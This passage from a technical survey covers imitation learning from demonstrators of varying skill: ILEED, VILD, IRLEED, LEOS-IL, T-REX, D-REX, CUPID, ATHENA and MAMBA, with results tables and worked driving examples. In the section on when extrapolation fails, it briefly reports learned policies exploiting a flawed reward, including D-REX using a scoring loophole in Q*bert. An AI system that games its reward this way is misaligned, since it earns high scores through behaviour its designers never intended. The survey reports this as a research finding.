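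| Demonstrators | Behaviour cloning | ILEED | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 39.3 | 46.7 | 7.4 |
| Okay | 45.3 | 53.3 | 8.0 |
| Better | 66.0 | 72.7 | 6.7 |
| Worse and okay | 55.3 | 59.3 | 4.0 |
| Worse and better | 73.3 | 77.3 | 4.0 |
| Okay and better | 74.0 | 77.3 | 3.3 |
| All six | 78.0 | 78.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 61.6 | 66.4 | 4.8 |

ILEED's gain is largest among people with the same Robomimic skill label, smaller when two groups are combined, and zero with all six people. If the gain came from telling good demonstrators from bad ones, it should be largest in the mixed groups, so this pattern suggests that ILEED helps more with scarce data than with mixed skill. But people with the same label can still differ in skill, and the smaller datasets leave more room for improvement. The figures are averages of three training runs, and several of the differences are smaller than the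 spread between runs.

ILEED's clearest success came when skill depended on the task. Each of three simulated demonstrators was expert at one of three tasks (unlocking a door, getting past lava or crossing an empty room) and acted almost entirely at random in the other two. ILEED scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator and 0.10 for behaviour cloning. Its score fell to 0.19 without the state embeddings and to 0.10 without the demonstrators' identities. When the demonstrators were more competent, each following the trained policy at least half the time in their weaker tasks, ILEED lost its advantage, scoring 0.86 compared with 0.90 for the best demonstrator.

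Beliaev and colleagues also used chess endgames played by humans to check whether the estimated levels match real skill. They divided the players into five groups by rating, and ILEED ranked all five correctly without seeing the ratings. The levels ranged from 0.921 to 0.933, and the top two groups differed by only 0.0001. The policy played badly, losing the equivalent of 3.3 pawns per move (behaviour cloning lost 4.0), so ILEED can rank people fairly well even when it can't learn the task.

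### People's faults are not random

Random choice poorly describes how people behave in the Robomimic data. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that the "better" and "worse" pairs of demonstrators differ mainly in speed on the nut task. The "worse" pair's demonstrations last 1.93 times as long, and pauses explain little of the difference. Policies trained on the slower demonstrations are also slow. With 100 demonstrations per policy, extending the time limit from 25 to 100 seconds raises the success rate from 35% to 52% for the "worse" policies, but only from 55% to 57% for the "better" ones.

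Guo and colleagues also express the gap in numbers of demonstrations. Matching a given success rate takes 1.55 times as many "worse" demonstrations as "better" ones when the arm has 25 seconds, but only 1.11 times as many when it has 100 seconds. When the arm has to move a can instead, the multiple falls only from 1.88 to 1.61, so slowness doesn't explain the whole gap on that task.

Mixing demonstrations from the two pairs also makes them less useful. A set with equal numbers of "better" and "worse" demonstrations needs about 13% more of them than their separate values predict. With 100 demonstrations and a limit of 100 seconds, a policy trained on the mixed set succeeds 47% of the time, compared with 52% for one trained on the "worse" set alone. This is what one would expect if fast and slow operators respond to the same state with different but consistent movements. Random errors would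 not produce this result, because replacing half of a noisy set with cleaner copies of the same behaviour should help. Adding "worse" demonstrations to an existing "better" set did raise success, so a team that already has them may have reason to keep them.

ILEED could mistake consistently slow operators for the skilled ones. Its likelihood counts every state–action pair equally, and the slower operators supply about two-thirds of those pairs in an evenly mixed set. If both groups are equally consistent, treating the slower group's behavior as the best policy therefore fits more of the data. ILEED's 77.3% success rate on the "worse and better" set gives no sign of this mistake, but Beliaev and colleagues don't report which of these operators it rated as skilled.

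### Inferring a reward as well

VILD assumes that each demonstrator aims for the best action and misses by a random amount. The misses follow a bell curve centred on zero, which is narrower for more skilled demonstrators. VILD uses inverse reinforcement learning to learn the widths of these curves together with a reward. This requires the learner to practise in the task or a simulator, where it can learn to recover from situations missing from the recordings.

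To learn the reward, VILD estimates the action that each demonstrator intended. Suppose the current reward favours a gap of about 1 metre when passing a van, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and a driver leaves 1.6 metres. If the driver's typical error is 0.1 metres, the best estimate of the intended gap is 1.48 metres, close to the recorded gap. If the typical error is 0.4 metres, the estimate is 1.12 metres, close to the gap the reward favours. VILD therefore learns mostly from skilled drivers and treats unskilled drivers' departures from the favoured gap mostly as error.

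*VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, tested the method with ten simulated demonstrators. In Ant, where a simulated four-legged robot has to run, VILD reached a return of 3,719, compared with 1,417 for the best of four methods that ignore skill. Most of the gain depended on an extra step that draws training examples more often from demonstrators with high estimated skill. Without that step, the return was 1,426. VILD ranked the demonstrators correctly, but its skill estimates were less accurate for the weakest ones, whose actions varied so much that there was little to compare.

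The 2020 version includes tests in which the assumption about errors was wrong. In one, the researchers created weak demonstrators by disturbing the internal settings of a good policy instead of adding noise to its actions. VILD still learned a good policy and estimated higher skill for the three best demonstrators than for the three worst. In another, it learned a reaching task from recordings people made of a robot arm, and did better than most alternatives. VILD's model of random errors can therefore be useful even when it is only roughly right.

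IRLEED models demonstrators who may be consistently wrong about the reward. Demonstrator i acts on the reward r + εᵢ, where r is the true reward and εᵢ is that person's error. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(βᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)), where Qᵢ is roughly the return the person expects from the action under their own reward. A high βᵢ means that the person reliably picks the action that looks best to them. For example, a driver who overestimates the danger of passing has a nonzero εᵢ, while one who judges the danger correctly but drives erratically has a low βᵢ. ILEED is the special case in which every εᵢ is zero and the method ignores how actions affect later states.

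Beliaev and Pedarsani's experiments in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, show when this matters. They gave each method recordings from three simulated demonstrators and compared the learned policy's return with the best demonstrator's.

| Demonstrators' faults | ILEED | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|
| Erratic, with the right goal | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| Consistent, with a wrong goal | 0.85 | 1.14 |
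| Both faults | 0.84 | 1.34 |
| Neither | 1.01 | 0.98 |

ILEED beats the best demonstrator when the faults are random but falls short when they are consistent, as its assumptions would suggest. However, the researchers generated these demonstrators from IRLEED's own model and drew each one's error independently. Independent errors tend to cancel when IRLEED estimates a reward that the demonstrators roughly share.

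A further test combined recordings of human Atari players with those of a trained program. Adding the human games raised IRLEED's score in Space Invaders from 768 to 910, while ILEED's barely changed, from 783 to 802. The human recordings were web browser screenshots whose colours and timing differed slightly from the simulator's, so this test has more to do with using mismatched data than with judging skill.

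IRLEED is not guaranteed to find the true reward. Each person's behaviour depends on the sum r + εᵢ, so adding a term to r and subtracting it from everyone's εᵢ leaves every prediction unchanged. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is only one of several rewards that fit best.

### Recognising who did what

LEOS-IL assumes that all the demonstrators draw on the same two policies, a best one and an inferior one, in proportions set by their expertise levels. The inferior policy can be anything, so faults don't have to be random. The method proceeds as follows:

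1. It starts with random guesses for everyone's expertise.
2. It trains a neural network to predict who produced each state–action pair. The network does this through a single score x, its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the best policy.
3. It re-estimates each person's expertise as the share of their pairs with a score above 0.5, and returns to step 2.
4. If everyone's estimated expertise comes out nearly the same, it starts again with new guesses.
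5. An expert checks a few of the scores. If most are the wrong way round, the method reverses them all.
6. The learner practises by reinforcement learning with −log(1 − x) as its reward, while the method keeps updating the scores.

In step 2, a demonstrator's identity can reveal the quality of a pair. Suppose two drivers supply equal amounts of data and have expertise levels of 0.9 and 0.1. A pair from the best policy came from the better driver with probability 0.9, and a pair from the inferior policy with probability 0.1. The probability that the better driver produced a pair with score x is therefore 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), or 0.1 + 0.8x. If the network assigns this a probability of 0.7, x is 0.75. If the drivers were equally skilled, the probability would always be one half, so it would carry no information about quality.

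LEOS-IL has an identifiability problem similar to ILEED's. Two drivers with expertise levels of 0.9 and 0.1, who mix purely good and purely bad driving, produce the same data as two drivers with levels of 1 and 0 whose "good" and "bad" driving are themselves blends. To rule out the blends, Pan and colleagues assume that some pairs could only have come from the best policy and others only from the inferior one. The expert in step 5 resolves a separate ambiguity, the all-flipped solution also seen in labelling. ILEED doesn't need an expert for this because it assumes that bad behaviour is random, whereas LEOS-IL allows it to be as orderly as good behaviour.

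Even with perfect scores, a learner may not find the best policy, because it could collect more reward by staying where the scores are highest than by completing the task. Pan and colleagues prove that the learner recovers the best policy if no available policy can gain from doing this, but that condition is strong and hard to check.

#### The results

Pan and colleagues tested LEOS-IL on four simulated movement tasks. They took the best policy from the end of a training run and an inferior one from an early stage, then mixed state–action pairs from the two to create six demonstrators with expertise levels from 0.1 to 0.9.

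| Task | Best policy | Inferior policy | ILEED | WGAIL | LEOS-IL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,766 | 1,266 | 1,428 | 1,744 | 6,085 |
| HalfCheetah | 15,948 | 4,030 | 1,526 | 4,336 | 8,751 |
| Swimmer | 340 | 42 | 17 | 116 | 305 |
| Walker2d | 5,639 | 554 | 440 | 665 | 3,959 |

WGAIL is a closer comparison to LEOS-IL than ILEED is, because it also trains in the simulator and gives more weight to demonstrations that seem better, while ILEED learned from the recordings alone. LEOS-IL outperformed both by a large margin. In Ant, it did slightly better than a standard method trained only on the pairs from the best policy, which reached 5,660.

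ILEED's scores partly reflect when its training stopped, because the table reports the average score of the last five saved versions of each policy. In Swimmer, ILEED's best version during training scored 345, more than LEOS-IL's 305. The recordings evidently contained enough information for ILEED to find a good policy, but an engineer without access to the true reward wouldn't know which version to keep.

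When demonstrators differed widely in skill, the average error in their estimated expertise levels was below 0.004 in all five tasks where Pan and colleagues measured it. When all six demonstrators were poor, with true levels from 0.05 to 0.15, the error was about 0.1 or more in three of the tasks, as large as the average true level. In Ant, the estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.25 and were in the right order, but about half the pairs that LEOS-IL labelled as coming from the best policy came from the inferior one.

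LEOS-IL nevertheless achieved a return of 5,932 in Ant with these poor demonstrators, because updating the scores during practice corrected most of the mistakes. In each round, the method treats the highest-scoring pairs, a fixed share of the total, as examples of the best policy. Pan and colleagues set that share to its true value, 10%. The return fell to 3,663 when they set it to 15%, and to 1,757 at 20%. Someone who didn't know the true share might use the method's own estimates of expertise, which averaged 20% in this test. Guessing low is safer, since a share of 5% still gave a return of 5,888.

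#### How far the results carry over

Pan and colleagues generated their demonstrators from exactly the mixture that LEOS-IL assumes. Each simulated demonstrator switched between the same two policies, and all the mistakes came from the worse one. The two policies' data were probably easy to tell apart, because a trained runner and a stumbling beginner reach different positions and speeds. In the test with widely varying skill, the first round of scores was already more than 99.9% accurate in all four tasks.

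Real demonstrators may be bad in several ways. Suppose some drivers are too timid, some are too aggressive and a few are good. Distinguishing timid from aggressive behaviour may be the easiest way to predict who is driving. LEOS-IL could then form its two groups by style, splitting good driving between them, and the expert's check would only determine which style is called the best policy. The people in the Robomimic data differ consistently in speed, so they would be a useful test, but LEOS-IL's experiments include no human demonstrators and no comparison with VILD or IRLEED.

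The expert has to check some labels, but only a few. Pan and colleagues used five checks and found that one did about as well. A single check is riskier when the scores are less accurate. In the Ant test with poor demonstrators, about 10% of the initial labels were wrong, and one check that fell on a wrong label could reverse the meaning of all the other labels.

### When everyone has the same fault

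Suppose every driver in the data passes parked vans without slowing down for hidden pedestrians. ILEED treats this as the best policy and all the drivers as experts at it. VILD assumes that drivers' errors average out to zero, so it would infer that every driver intended the shared speed. IRLEED can attribute the drivers' shared indifference to pedestrians to the true reward instead of their individual errors, without fitting the data any worse.

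LEOS-IL would give the habit a neutral score, because it doesn't help to identify the driver. A pair scores 0.5 if the two policies produce it equally often. Slowing down would probably score lower, because it appears in nobody's recordings and the method is trained to give the learner's own behaviour lower scores. If the drivers who are best at everything else also pass fastest, LEOS-IL would reward speed as a sign of skill.

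One careful driver among ten may not be enough to correct the others. Suppose each driver makes one decision between two actions, and nine pass at full speed while one slows down. If ILEED has estimated the careful driver's expertise at 0.99 from other situations, that driver's choice favours slowing down by 0.995 to 0.005, or 199 to 1. If the other nine each have an expertise of 0.5, each of their choices favours full speed by 3 to 1, and together they favour it by almost 20,000 to 1. ILEED would then learn to pass at full speed and might lower its estimate of the careful driver's expertise. If the nine each had an expertise of only 0.2, their combined odds would be about 38 to 1, and ILEED would learn to slow down.

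Estimating skill can therefore protect a learner from a majority that is visibly unreliable in other situations, but not from competent people who share a blind spot. An expert checking LEOS-IL's scores might happen to see a car speeding past a van and object, but the method would count that objection only as one vote on whether to reverse all the scores, so the fault would remain.

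## How much does it help to check, rank or discuss a few demonstrations?

Recordings alone can't show that every driver passes parked vans too fast. Someone has to notice and tell the learner, but that person has time to review only a small part of the data. Researchers have tried asking for several kinds of help.

| Help | Question someone has to answer | Amount in one test |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | How likely is it that this action came from the best policy? | A fifth of all state–action pairs |
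| Rankings | Which of these recordings is better? | 12 recordings per game |
| Trial results | Did the robot complete the task? | 25 attempts by a real robot |
| Good examples | Which demonstrations should the robot's behaviour resemble? | 10 demonstrations |
| Answers from chosen teachers | Which of these two options is better? | 100 answers |
| Discussion | What is the right answer, given everyone's reasons? | 3 specialists, 240 biopsies |

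LEOS-IL needs even less, between one and five checks, but these only settle which of its two groups of actions is the good one.

### Scores for single actions

Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, suppose that someone can give a state–action pair x a confidence score r(x), the probability that it came from the best policy. By Bayes' rule, the best policy produces x with probability

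r(x) × p(x) / α,

where p(x) is the share of x in the pooled data and α is the average score. A learner can therefore imitate the best policy by counting each pair r(x)/α times. If α is one third, a pair with a score of 0.9 counts 2.7 times and a pair with a score of 0.1 counts 0.3 times.

Scoring every pair would take a lot of work, so Wu and colleagues propose two methods that need only some of the scores. Both build on GAIL, which trains a second network to distinguish the learner's actions from the demonstrators' and rewards the learner when its actions are hard to distinguish.

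- 2IWIL first trains a classifier to predict the missing scores, counting each scored pair as r of a good example and 1 − r of a bad one. It then runs GAIL on the reweighted data.
- IC-GAIL doesn't predict scores. It blends the learner's behaviour with the bad part of the data, which it obtains by weighting the scored pairs by 1 − r. It then trains the learner until the blend resembles the whole data set. Since both sides contain the same bad part, they match exactly only if the learner behaves like the best policy.

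In the tests, a well-trained policy and two partly trained ones each supplied a third of the data, and a fifth of the pairs had scores. IC-GAIL came close to the best policy in four simulated movement tasks. 2IWIL learned faster but usually finished lower. Training on only the scored pairs did much worse, and in one walking task it achieved about 20% of the possible improvement over random actions.

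These scores came from a classifier that Wu and colleagues had trained on the demonstrations, not from people. Adding random noise to the scores did little harm, but people's errors may not be random. For example, someone who likes brisk driving would overrate every fast pass. Scoring by hand would also take considerable work. At ten state–action pairs a second, a fifth of one hour's driving requires 7,200 scores.

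Later researchers have found such scores hard to obtain. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) had no confidence scores for its comparison with 2IWIL and IC-GAIL, so it used each demonstrator's normalised reward, which an imitation learner normally doesn't have. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) learns the scores along with the policy, adjusting them to improve a separate measure of the policy's quality, which someone has to supply in place of the scores.

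Reweighting also can't supply good behavior that the recordings lack. If every driver passes too fast, every pass deserves a low score, and the learner has no good one to copy.

### Rankings that lead beyond the best demonstration

Rankings can help a learner do something that nobody demonstrated. Suppose three drivers pass a van with gaps of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 metres, and an instructor ranks the widest gap best. A reward that rises with the gap fits this ranking, and a learner that maximises it will leave more than 0.8 metres. But the ranking doesn't set an upper limit on the gap, so the learner may steer too far from the van and drive onto the opposite pavement.

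T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, turns this idea into an algorithm:

1. Someone ranks the demonstrations from worst to best.
2. A neural network gives each state a reward, and the method adds these up over a recording to get a total R.
3. The method predicts that recording B ranks above recording A with probability exp(R_B) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)), and adjusts the network to make the actual ranking as probable as possible.
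4. The learner practises by reinforcement learning with the network's reward.

T-REX mostly compares short excerpts, to get more training examples from a few demonstrations. In the Atari games, the excerpt from the better demonstration never starts earlier than the one from the worse demonstration, which encourages a reward that grows as the game progresses. Unlike ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, T-REX rules out a reward of zero everywhere, because that wouldn't explain any ranking. It also doesn't need the demonstrators' actions.

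Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) introduce D-REX, which needs no human rankings, in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. They train a policy to imitate the demonstrations, then record it acting with different amounts of added randomness. They assume that more randomness makes the behaviour worse, so they rank the recordings from least to most random and run T-REX on that ranking.

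The table shows results for six Atari games. The two methods had different demonstrations, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
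| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games, and D-REX did so in eight of nine tasks, two of which involved simulated robots. Both results come from the best of three training runs, chosen by the true score, which someone with only the learned reward wouldn't have.

The table's T-REX rankings are also perfect because they come from the true scores. Brown and colleagues then asked paid online workers to compare the recordings in pairs, and took the most common of six answers for each pair. Depending on the game, the workers' preferences were right 63% to 88% of the time. With these rankings, T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In a test with a simulated hopping robot, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs.

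If a demonstrator is visibly improving, the demonstrations can be ranked by date, without anyone judging them. For recordings of a learning program, ranking later ones higher usually worked about as well as ranking them by score. This could also work for a trainee who practises the same task for weeks, but the ranking would be wrong for a person who grows careless with experience.

### When extrapolation fails

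Brown and colleagues prove that a learner is certain to beat the demonstrators' average return if

J* − J_D > d + 2e / (1 − γ).

J* is the best possible return, J_D is the demonstrators' average return, and e is the largest error in the learned reward for any state. Each reward counts γ times as much as the one before, and d measures how far the learner's behaviour differs from the best policy's. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per state adds 2 to the right-hand side, so the demonstrators must fall short of the best return by more than 2, even when d is zero. The guarantee therefore applies most easily when the demonstrators are poor, and it offers little to an engineer whose demonstrators are already near the best.

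The failures in the table have different causes. In Pong, T-REX learned a reward that favoured long games without a decisive result. In Hero, a more complex game, the learned reward matched the true score poorly and the learner scored nothing. In Q*bert, the reward was also poor, but the learner stumbled on a repeatable way to score points that was not in any demonstration. In the same game, D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. A very high score can therefore come from behaviour the demonstrators never intended.

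D-REX is also likely to reward a fault that all the demonstrators share. If all drivers pass vans too fast, the clone does too, and its least random recordings, which D-REX ranks highest, show the habit most consistently. An instructor who ranked the same drivers for T-REX could prefer the slower ones, and the learner could then pass vans more slowly than any of them.

Both methods are seven years old, and later work has mostly changed where the rankings come from or how much they have to explain. In *TROFI* (2025), a method for learning without practice, someone ranks part of a data set, and a reward learned from those rankings scores all of it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) replaces rankings with a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best.

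*SPLASH! Sample-efficient Preference-based inverse reinforcement learning for Long-horizon Adversarial tasks* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) addresses long games against an opponent. Short excerpts from such games may be hard to compare because they show different parts of the task, such as attacking and defending. Ranking later excerpts higher also makes the learned reward rise with time, even for a side that is losing. SPLASH compares whole games and discards any ranking that contradicts the final score. In a simulated game of capture the flag between boats, its reward tracked gains and losses much better than D-REX's. But Crowley and colleagues didn't train a policy on that reward. The real boats they tested ran a cloned policy, which won one game, lost one and drew one.

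Other methods use judgements to decide how much each demonstration should count. Pan and colleagues describe two of them. L2D learns from a few quality labels to recognise good demonstrations in different styles. PAIL learns a reward from people's preferences between pairs of recordings, then uses that reward to reweight the demonstrations and add the learner's best attempts to them.

### Letting the robot's attempts choose the data

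A demonstration that looks good to an expert may still be of little use to the learner. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates each demonstration's effect on the trained policy.

1. They train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. The robot attempts the task, and each attempt counts as +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails.
3. For every action in these attempts, they estimate how much more probable the policy would have made it if a given demonstration had counted slightly more. This estimate, called an *influence function*, avoids retraining the policy for each demonstration.
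4. They add up these effects, with a plus sign for successful attempts and a minus sign for failures.
5. They remove the demonstrations with the lowest totals and train again.

The person only has to recognise success. The order of the demonstrations settled after 25 to 50 attempts on two simulated tasks and 50 to 100 on a harder one. The calculation takes about as much computing as training the policy.

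In one experiment, a real robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like cover. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and the rest picked it up. Agia and colleagues then shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and the retrained policies succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. A standard quality measure kept too many of the sliding demonstrations because it scored the more varied pick-up movements lower. CUPID had an advantage because it used attempts made with the altered bin. Before the weight changed, it would not have singled out the sliding demonstrations for removal.

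Removing demonstrations can hurt. When simulated robots put a square nut on a rod, removing almost any demonstration lowered success, even though some came from people whose skill was labeled "worse". For lifting an object, about 15% of the data was enough. Agia and colleagues note that their method scores demonstrations one at a time, so it may keep several that teach the same thing.

The method in *Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need the robot to attempt the task. It starts from a few good demonstrations, ten in the simulated test, and looks for training data that would help a policy predict them. It scores each state–action pair against only its closest match among the good examples, since examples of grasping help little with learning to reach. It then averages these scores over the whole demonstration. The resulting policies outperformed those from two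 similarity-based methods by up to 23.2% in simulation and 30.0% on real robots. The simulated test was fairly easy, though, because half of its 200 demonstrations were outright failures. Whoever picks the good examples also decides what counts as good, so any fault those examples share is treated as good too.

CUPID works on small policies for one task. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to robot models with billions of parameters that learn many tasks together. Its shortcuts reduced the computing time for 50 tasks from 8,055 to 26 hours on a graphics processor. The researchers also compared four training sets on real robots, with 25 attempts at each of six tasks.

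| Training data | Success |
|---|---|
| All 720 demonstrations | 60.0% |
| Two thirds, chosen by ATHENA | 68.0% |
| Two thirds, chosen at random | 50.0% |
| Two thirds, chosen by an expert definition of quality | 47.3% |

ATHENA's lead over the full data set, 12 successes in 150 attempts, could be luck, but its lead over the expert definition is too large to be luck. The expert definition did no better than random choice, perhaps because all 720 demonstrations were already good and there was little to distinguish them.

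Trial results take little effort to collect and are useful when failure is common and obvious, but they are much less useful for rare accidents. If speeding past a van causes one collision in 10,000 passes, 25 attempts will almost certainly all count as successes, and the method will favour the demonstrations that led to them. A simulator that scores alternative driving paths can test far more cases, but it detects only the dangers that its scoring rule covers.

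### Whom to ask

When several people can answer questions, asking the most reliable one seems the obvious choice. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, show that it can be the wrong one. Their learner asks a *teacher* which of two options is better. If the better option's reward is higher by Δ, the teacher chooses it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)),

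where β is the teacher's reliability. A teacher with β = 0 guesses, and one with a very high β is almost always right.

Suppose the learner already knows that passing the van is better than waiting, but not whether the difference is 1 or 3. A teacher with β = 10 says "pass" more than 99.99% of the time in both cases, so the learner gains almost no information about the size of the difference. A teacher with β = 1 says "pass" 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and 95% if it is 3. Because this teacher makes more mistakes when the difference is smaller, the mistake rate helps the learner estimate its size. If the learner doesn't yet know which action is better, the teacher with β = 10 is far more useful. With a difference of 1 in either direction, that teacher is about 22,000 times as likely to choose the better action as the worse one, compared with 2.7 times for the teacher with β = 1.

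Barnett and colleagues' method calculates which teacher's answer would most reduce the expected error in the learned reward. They tested it by simulating 21 teachers who compared restaurants on cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options. Across 100 questions, the method learned the reward more accurately than always asking the most reliable teacher or choosing one at random. It began with reliable teachers and moved to less reliable ones as it became more certain.

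A more accurate reward doesn't always mean a better policy. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged but would count as an error under Barnett and colleagues' measures. Some of what the less reliable teachers reveal may therefore not change what the learner does. The questions were also random. A learner that could choose its questions might find out how much better passing is by asking a reliable teacher to compare waiting with slower and slower ways of passing.

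The method requires knowing each teacher's β, and it assumes that mistakes become rarer as the difference between the options grows. The driver who consistently misjudges gaps breaks that assumption by always saying "wait", which the learner would take as strong evidence that waiting is better. Barnett and colleagues also assume that all the teachers want the same thing.

### What discussion adds

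A researcher can also have several experts discuss a case until they agree, which is known as *adjudication*. Suppose three specialists are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors. A majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If whoever is right always persuades the others, the group is wrong only when all three start out wrong, so it is right 99.2% of the time. If the other two always defer to the most senior specialist, the group is right only 80% of the time. The specialists end up agreeing in both cases, so their agreement doesn't show which happened.

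Discussion helps most when one person has seen something the others missed and can point to it. In *TASTE*, the test of judgements about research proposals, a partner could quickly correct a misreading or point out earlier work. But someone who gives way in a disagreement about how much novelty should count hasn't necessarily learned anything.

*TASTE* also provides a better test of whether discussion helps than agreement within a group, because two pairs of researchers discussed each proposal independently. If discussion leads people towards the right answer, the two pairs should agree more with each other afterwards. Overall they did not, and agreement between the pairs rose only among strongly confident judgements. Discussion may have helped with the clear cases, or it may have changed which cases people felt confident about.

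In the breast biopsy study, the three specialists who set the reference diagnoses had only about 60 disputed cases to discuss, a manageable number. But when specialists discuss only their disagreements, they never revisit a case in which they all made the same mistake. Neither study shows how much more accurate a model becomes when trained on labels that people have discussed.

Even a small set of adjudicated cases can help as an answer key for methods like Dawid and Skene's, which can't otherwise distinguish a shared mistake from the truth. But any error in the key counts against the labellers who were right. Keeping everyone's first answers takes almost no effort and makes deference easier to detect. If the final answer nearly always matches the senior specialist's first one, even when the other two had agreed on something else, the discussion has added little to asking that specialist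 alone. The first answers also preserve the disagreement, which a learner needs if the case was truly ambiguous. In the parked van example, discussion wouldn't reveal a cyclist whom none of the instructors could see, but a recording from a second camera might.

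## What can be guaranteed about the learned policy?

A policy that succeeds in 25 trials can still fail in a situation nobody tried. A mathematical guarantee covers every situation that meets its assumptions, so its value depends on how realistic those assumptions are. What can be guaranteed depends mainly on what the learner has access to.

| What the learner has | What can be guaranteed | Main condition |
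|---|---|---|
| Rewards, practice, and demonstrators who can take over | A return at least as high as the best demonstrator's | Accurate estimates of how well each demonstrator would do |
| Recordings only | A return close to the demonstrators' average | Enough recordings of the relevant states |
| Recordings, and a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short | A limited loss under every reward that fits | The stated limits are correct |
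| A demonstrator who answers when asked | Events that are rare under the demonstrator stay rare | The learner's models include an accurate one |

### With rewards and the chance to act

The strongest guarantees apply when the learner can practise, observe rewards and hand control to a demonstrator partway through an episode. The *state-wise maximum*, f(s) = max_k V^k(s), is the highest expected return if a single demonstrator k finishes the episode from state s. A *max-following* policy copies the demonstrator with the highest value in each state.

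Cheng and colleagues prove that this policy does at least as well as every demonstrator from every state. Define the advantage of an action as

A(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[f(s′)] − f(s),

where s′ is the next state. The *performance difference lemma* says that for any policy π

V^π(s₀) − f(s₀) = E_π[A(s₀, a₀) + A(s₁, a₁) + … + A(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1})].

This follows from summing the terms along an episode. The rewards add up to the return, and each f(s′) cancels with the −f(s) of the next step. Since f is zero once the episode is over, the only f term left is −f(s₀). A policy whose expected advantage is never negative therefore has a return of at least f from every state.

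Max-following meets this condition. Suppose demonstrator j has the highest value in state s, so that f(s) = V^j(s). The next state's value f(s′) is at least V^j(s′), because f is the maximum of the demonstrators' values. The expected advantage of j's action is then at least E[r(s, a) + V^j(s′)] − V^j(s), which is zero by the definition of V^j.

#### Two poor drivers who make a good one

In an example from Cheng and colleagues, one demonstrator always goes left and the other always goes right. Each gets a return of 1/2. Switching between them once gives 3/4, and switching twice gives 1, the best possible return.

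A learner might find such a combination or miss it. For example, suppose a driving route has a parked van followed by a roundabout, and a driver earns 50 points for handling each one well.

| | Van | Roundabout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First driver | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Second driver | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Best combination | 50 | 50 | 100 |

At the van, both drivers have an expected return of 50, so max-following may choose either. If it chooses the first driver, it switches to the second at the roundabout and earns 100. If it chooses the second, it does not switch and earns 50. The guarantee holds in both cases, since it only requires a return of at least 50.

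*Max-aggregation* avoids this by choosing the action with the largest advantage. At the van, the first driver's action earns 50 and leads to a roundabout where the second driver can earn another 50. That action has an advantage of 50, while the second driver's action has an advantage of 0, so max-aggregation always earns 100. If one demonstrator is the best in every state, max-following just copies that demonstrator, while max-aggregation can also improve on them.

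Max-aggregation has the same guarantee, but it can earn less than max-following. The function f values each state as if a single demonstrator will finish the episode, although the policy can switch again later. In another of Cheng and colleagues' examples, max-aggregation heads for a state where f is 0.75 instead of one where it is 0.7, and earns 0.75. Max-following goes the other way, switches demonstrators twice and earns the best possible return.

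#### Learning the values

Both policies require knowing how well each demonstrator would do in each state. Cheng and colleagues' algorithm, MAMBA, learns this by practice:

1. The learner acts until a random moment, then a randomly chosen demonstrator finishes the episode.
2. The rewards after the handover improve the estimate of that demonstrator's value.
3. The learner acts through another full episode, and MAMBA makes actions with a high estimated advantage more probable.

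A setting λ controls how far MAMBA looks ahead. The policy is trained to make a one-step improvement on f when λ is 0, while setting λ to 1 turns MAMBA into ordinary reinforcement learning, which can find the optimal policy but needs more training.

MAMBA's guarantee is a *regret bound*, where regret means how much worse the learner did than the best fixed policy available to it. After N rounds, the best policy the learner has produced has an expected return of at least

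f(s₀) + Δ − ε − C(β + √(ν/N)),

where C is a constant. Δ is the expected gain from looking ahead, which is never negative. In the route with the van, f(s₀) is 50 and Δ is another 50. With λ = 0, ε is what the learner loses if its network can't represent a policy as good as max-aggregation. The last term comes from errors in the updates, with β for their bias and ν for their variance. More rounds reduce the effect of the variance but leave the bias, which comes from wrong estimates of the demonstrators' values.

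Rare accidents can easily cause such a bias. In the parked van example, a careless driver who collides once in 2,000 passes does worse on average than one who waits. But this driver has a 61% chance of completing 1,000 test passes without a collision. The estimate would then include only the few seconds that passing takes, and the maximum would favour the careless driver.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on four simulated control tasks, MAMBA beat ordinary reinforcement learning and an earlier method that learned from only the best demonstrator. Adding strictly weaker demonstrators often helped, but less so in the more complex tasks, where the learner had to divide the same amount of practice among more value estimates.

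#### Choosing whom to try

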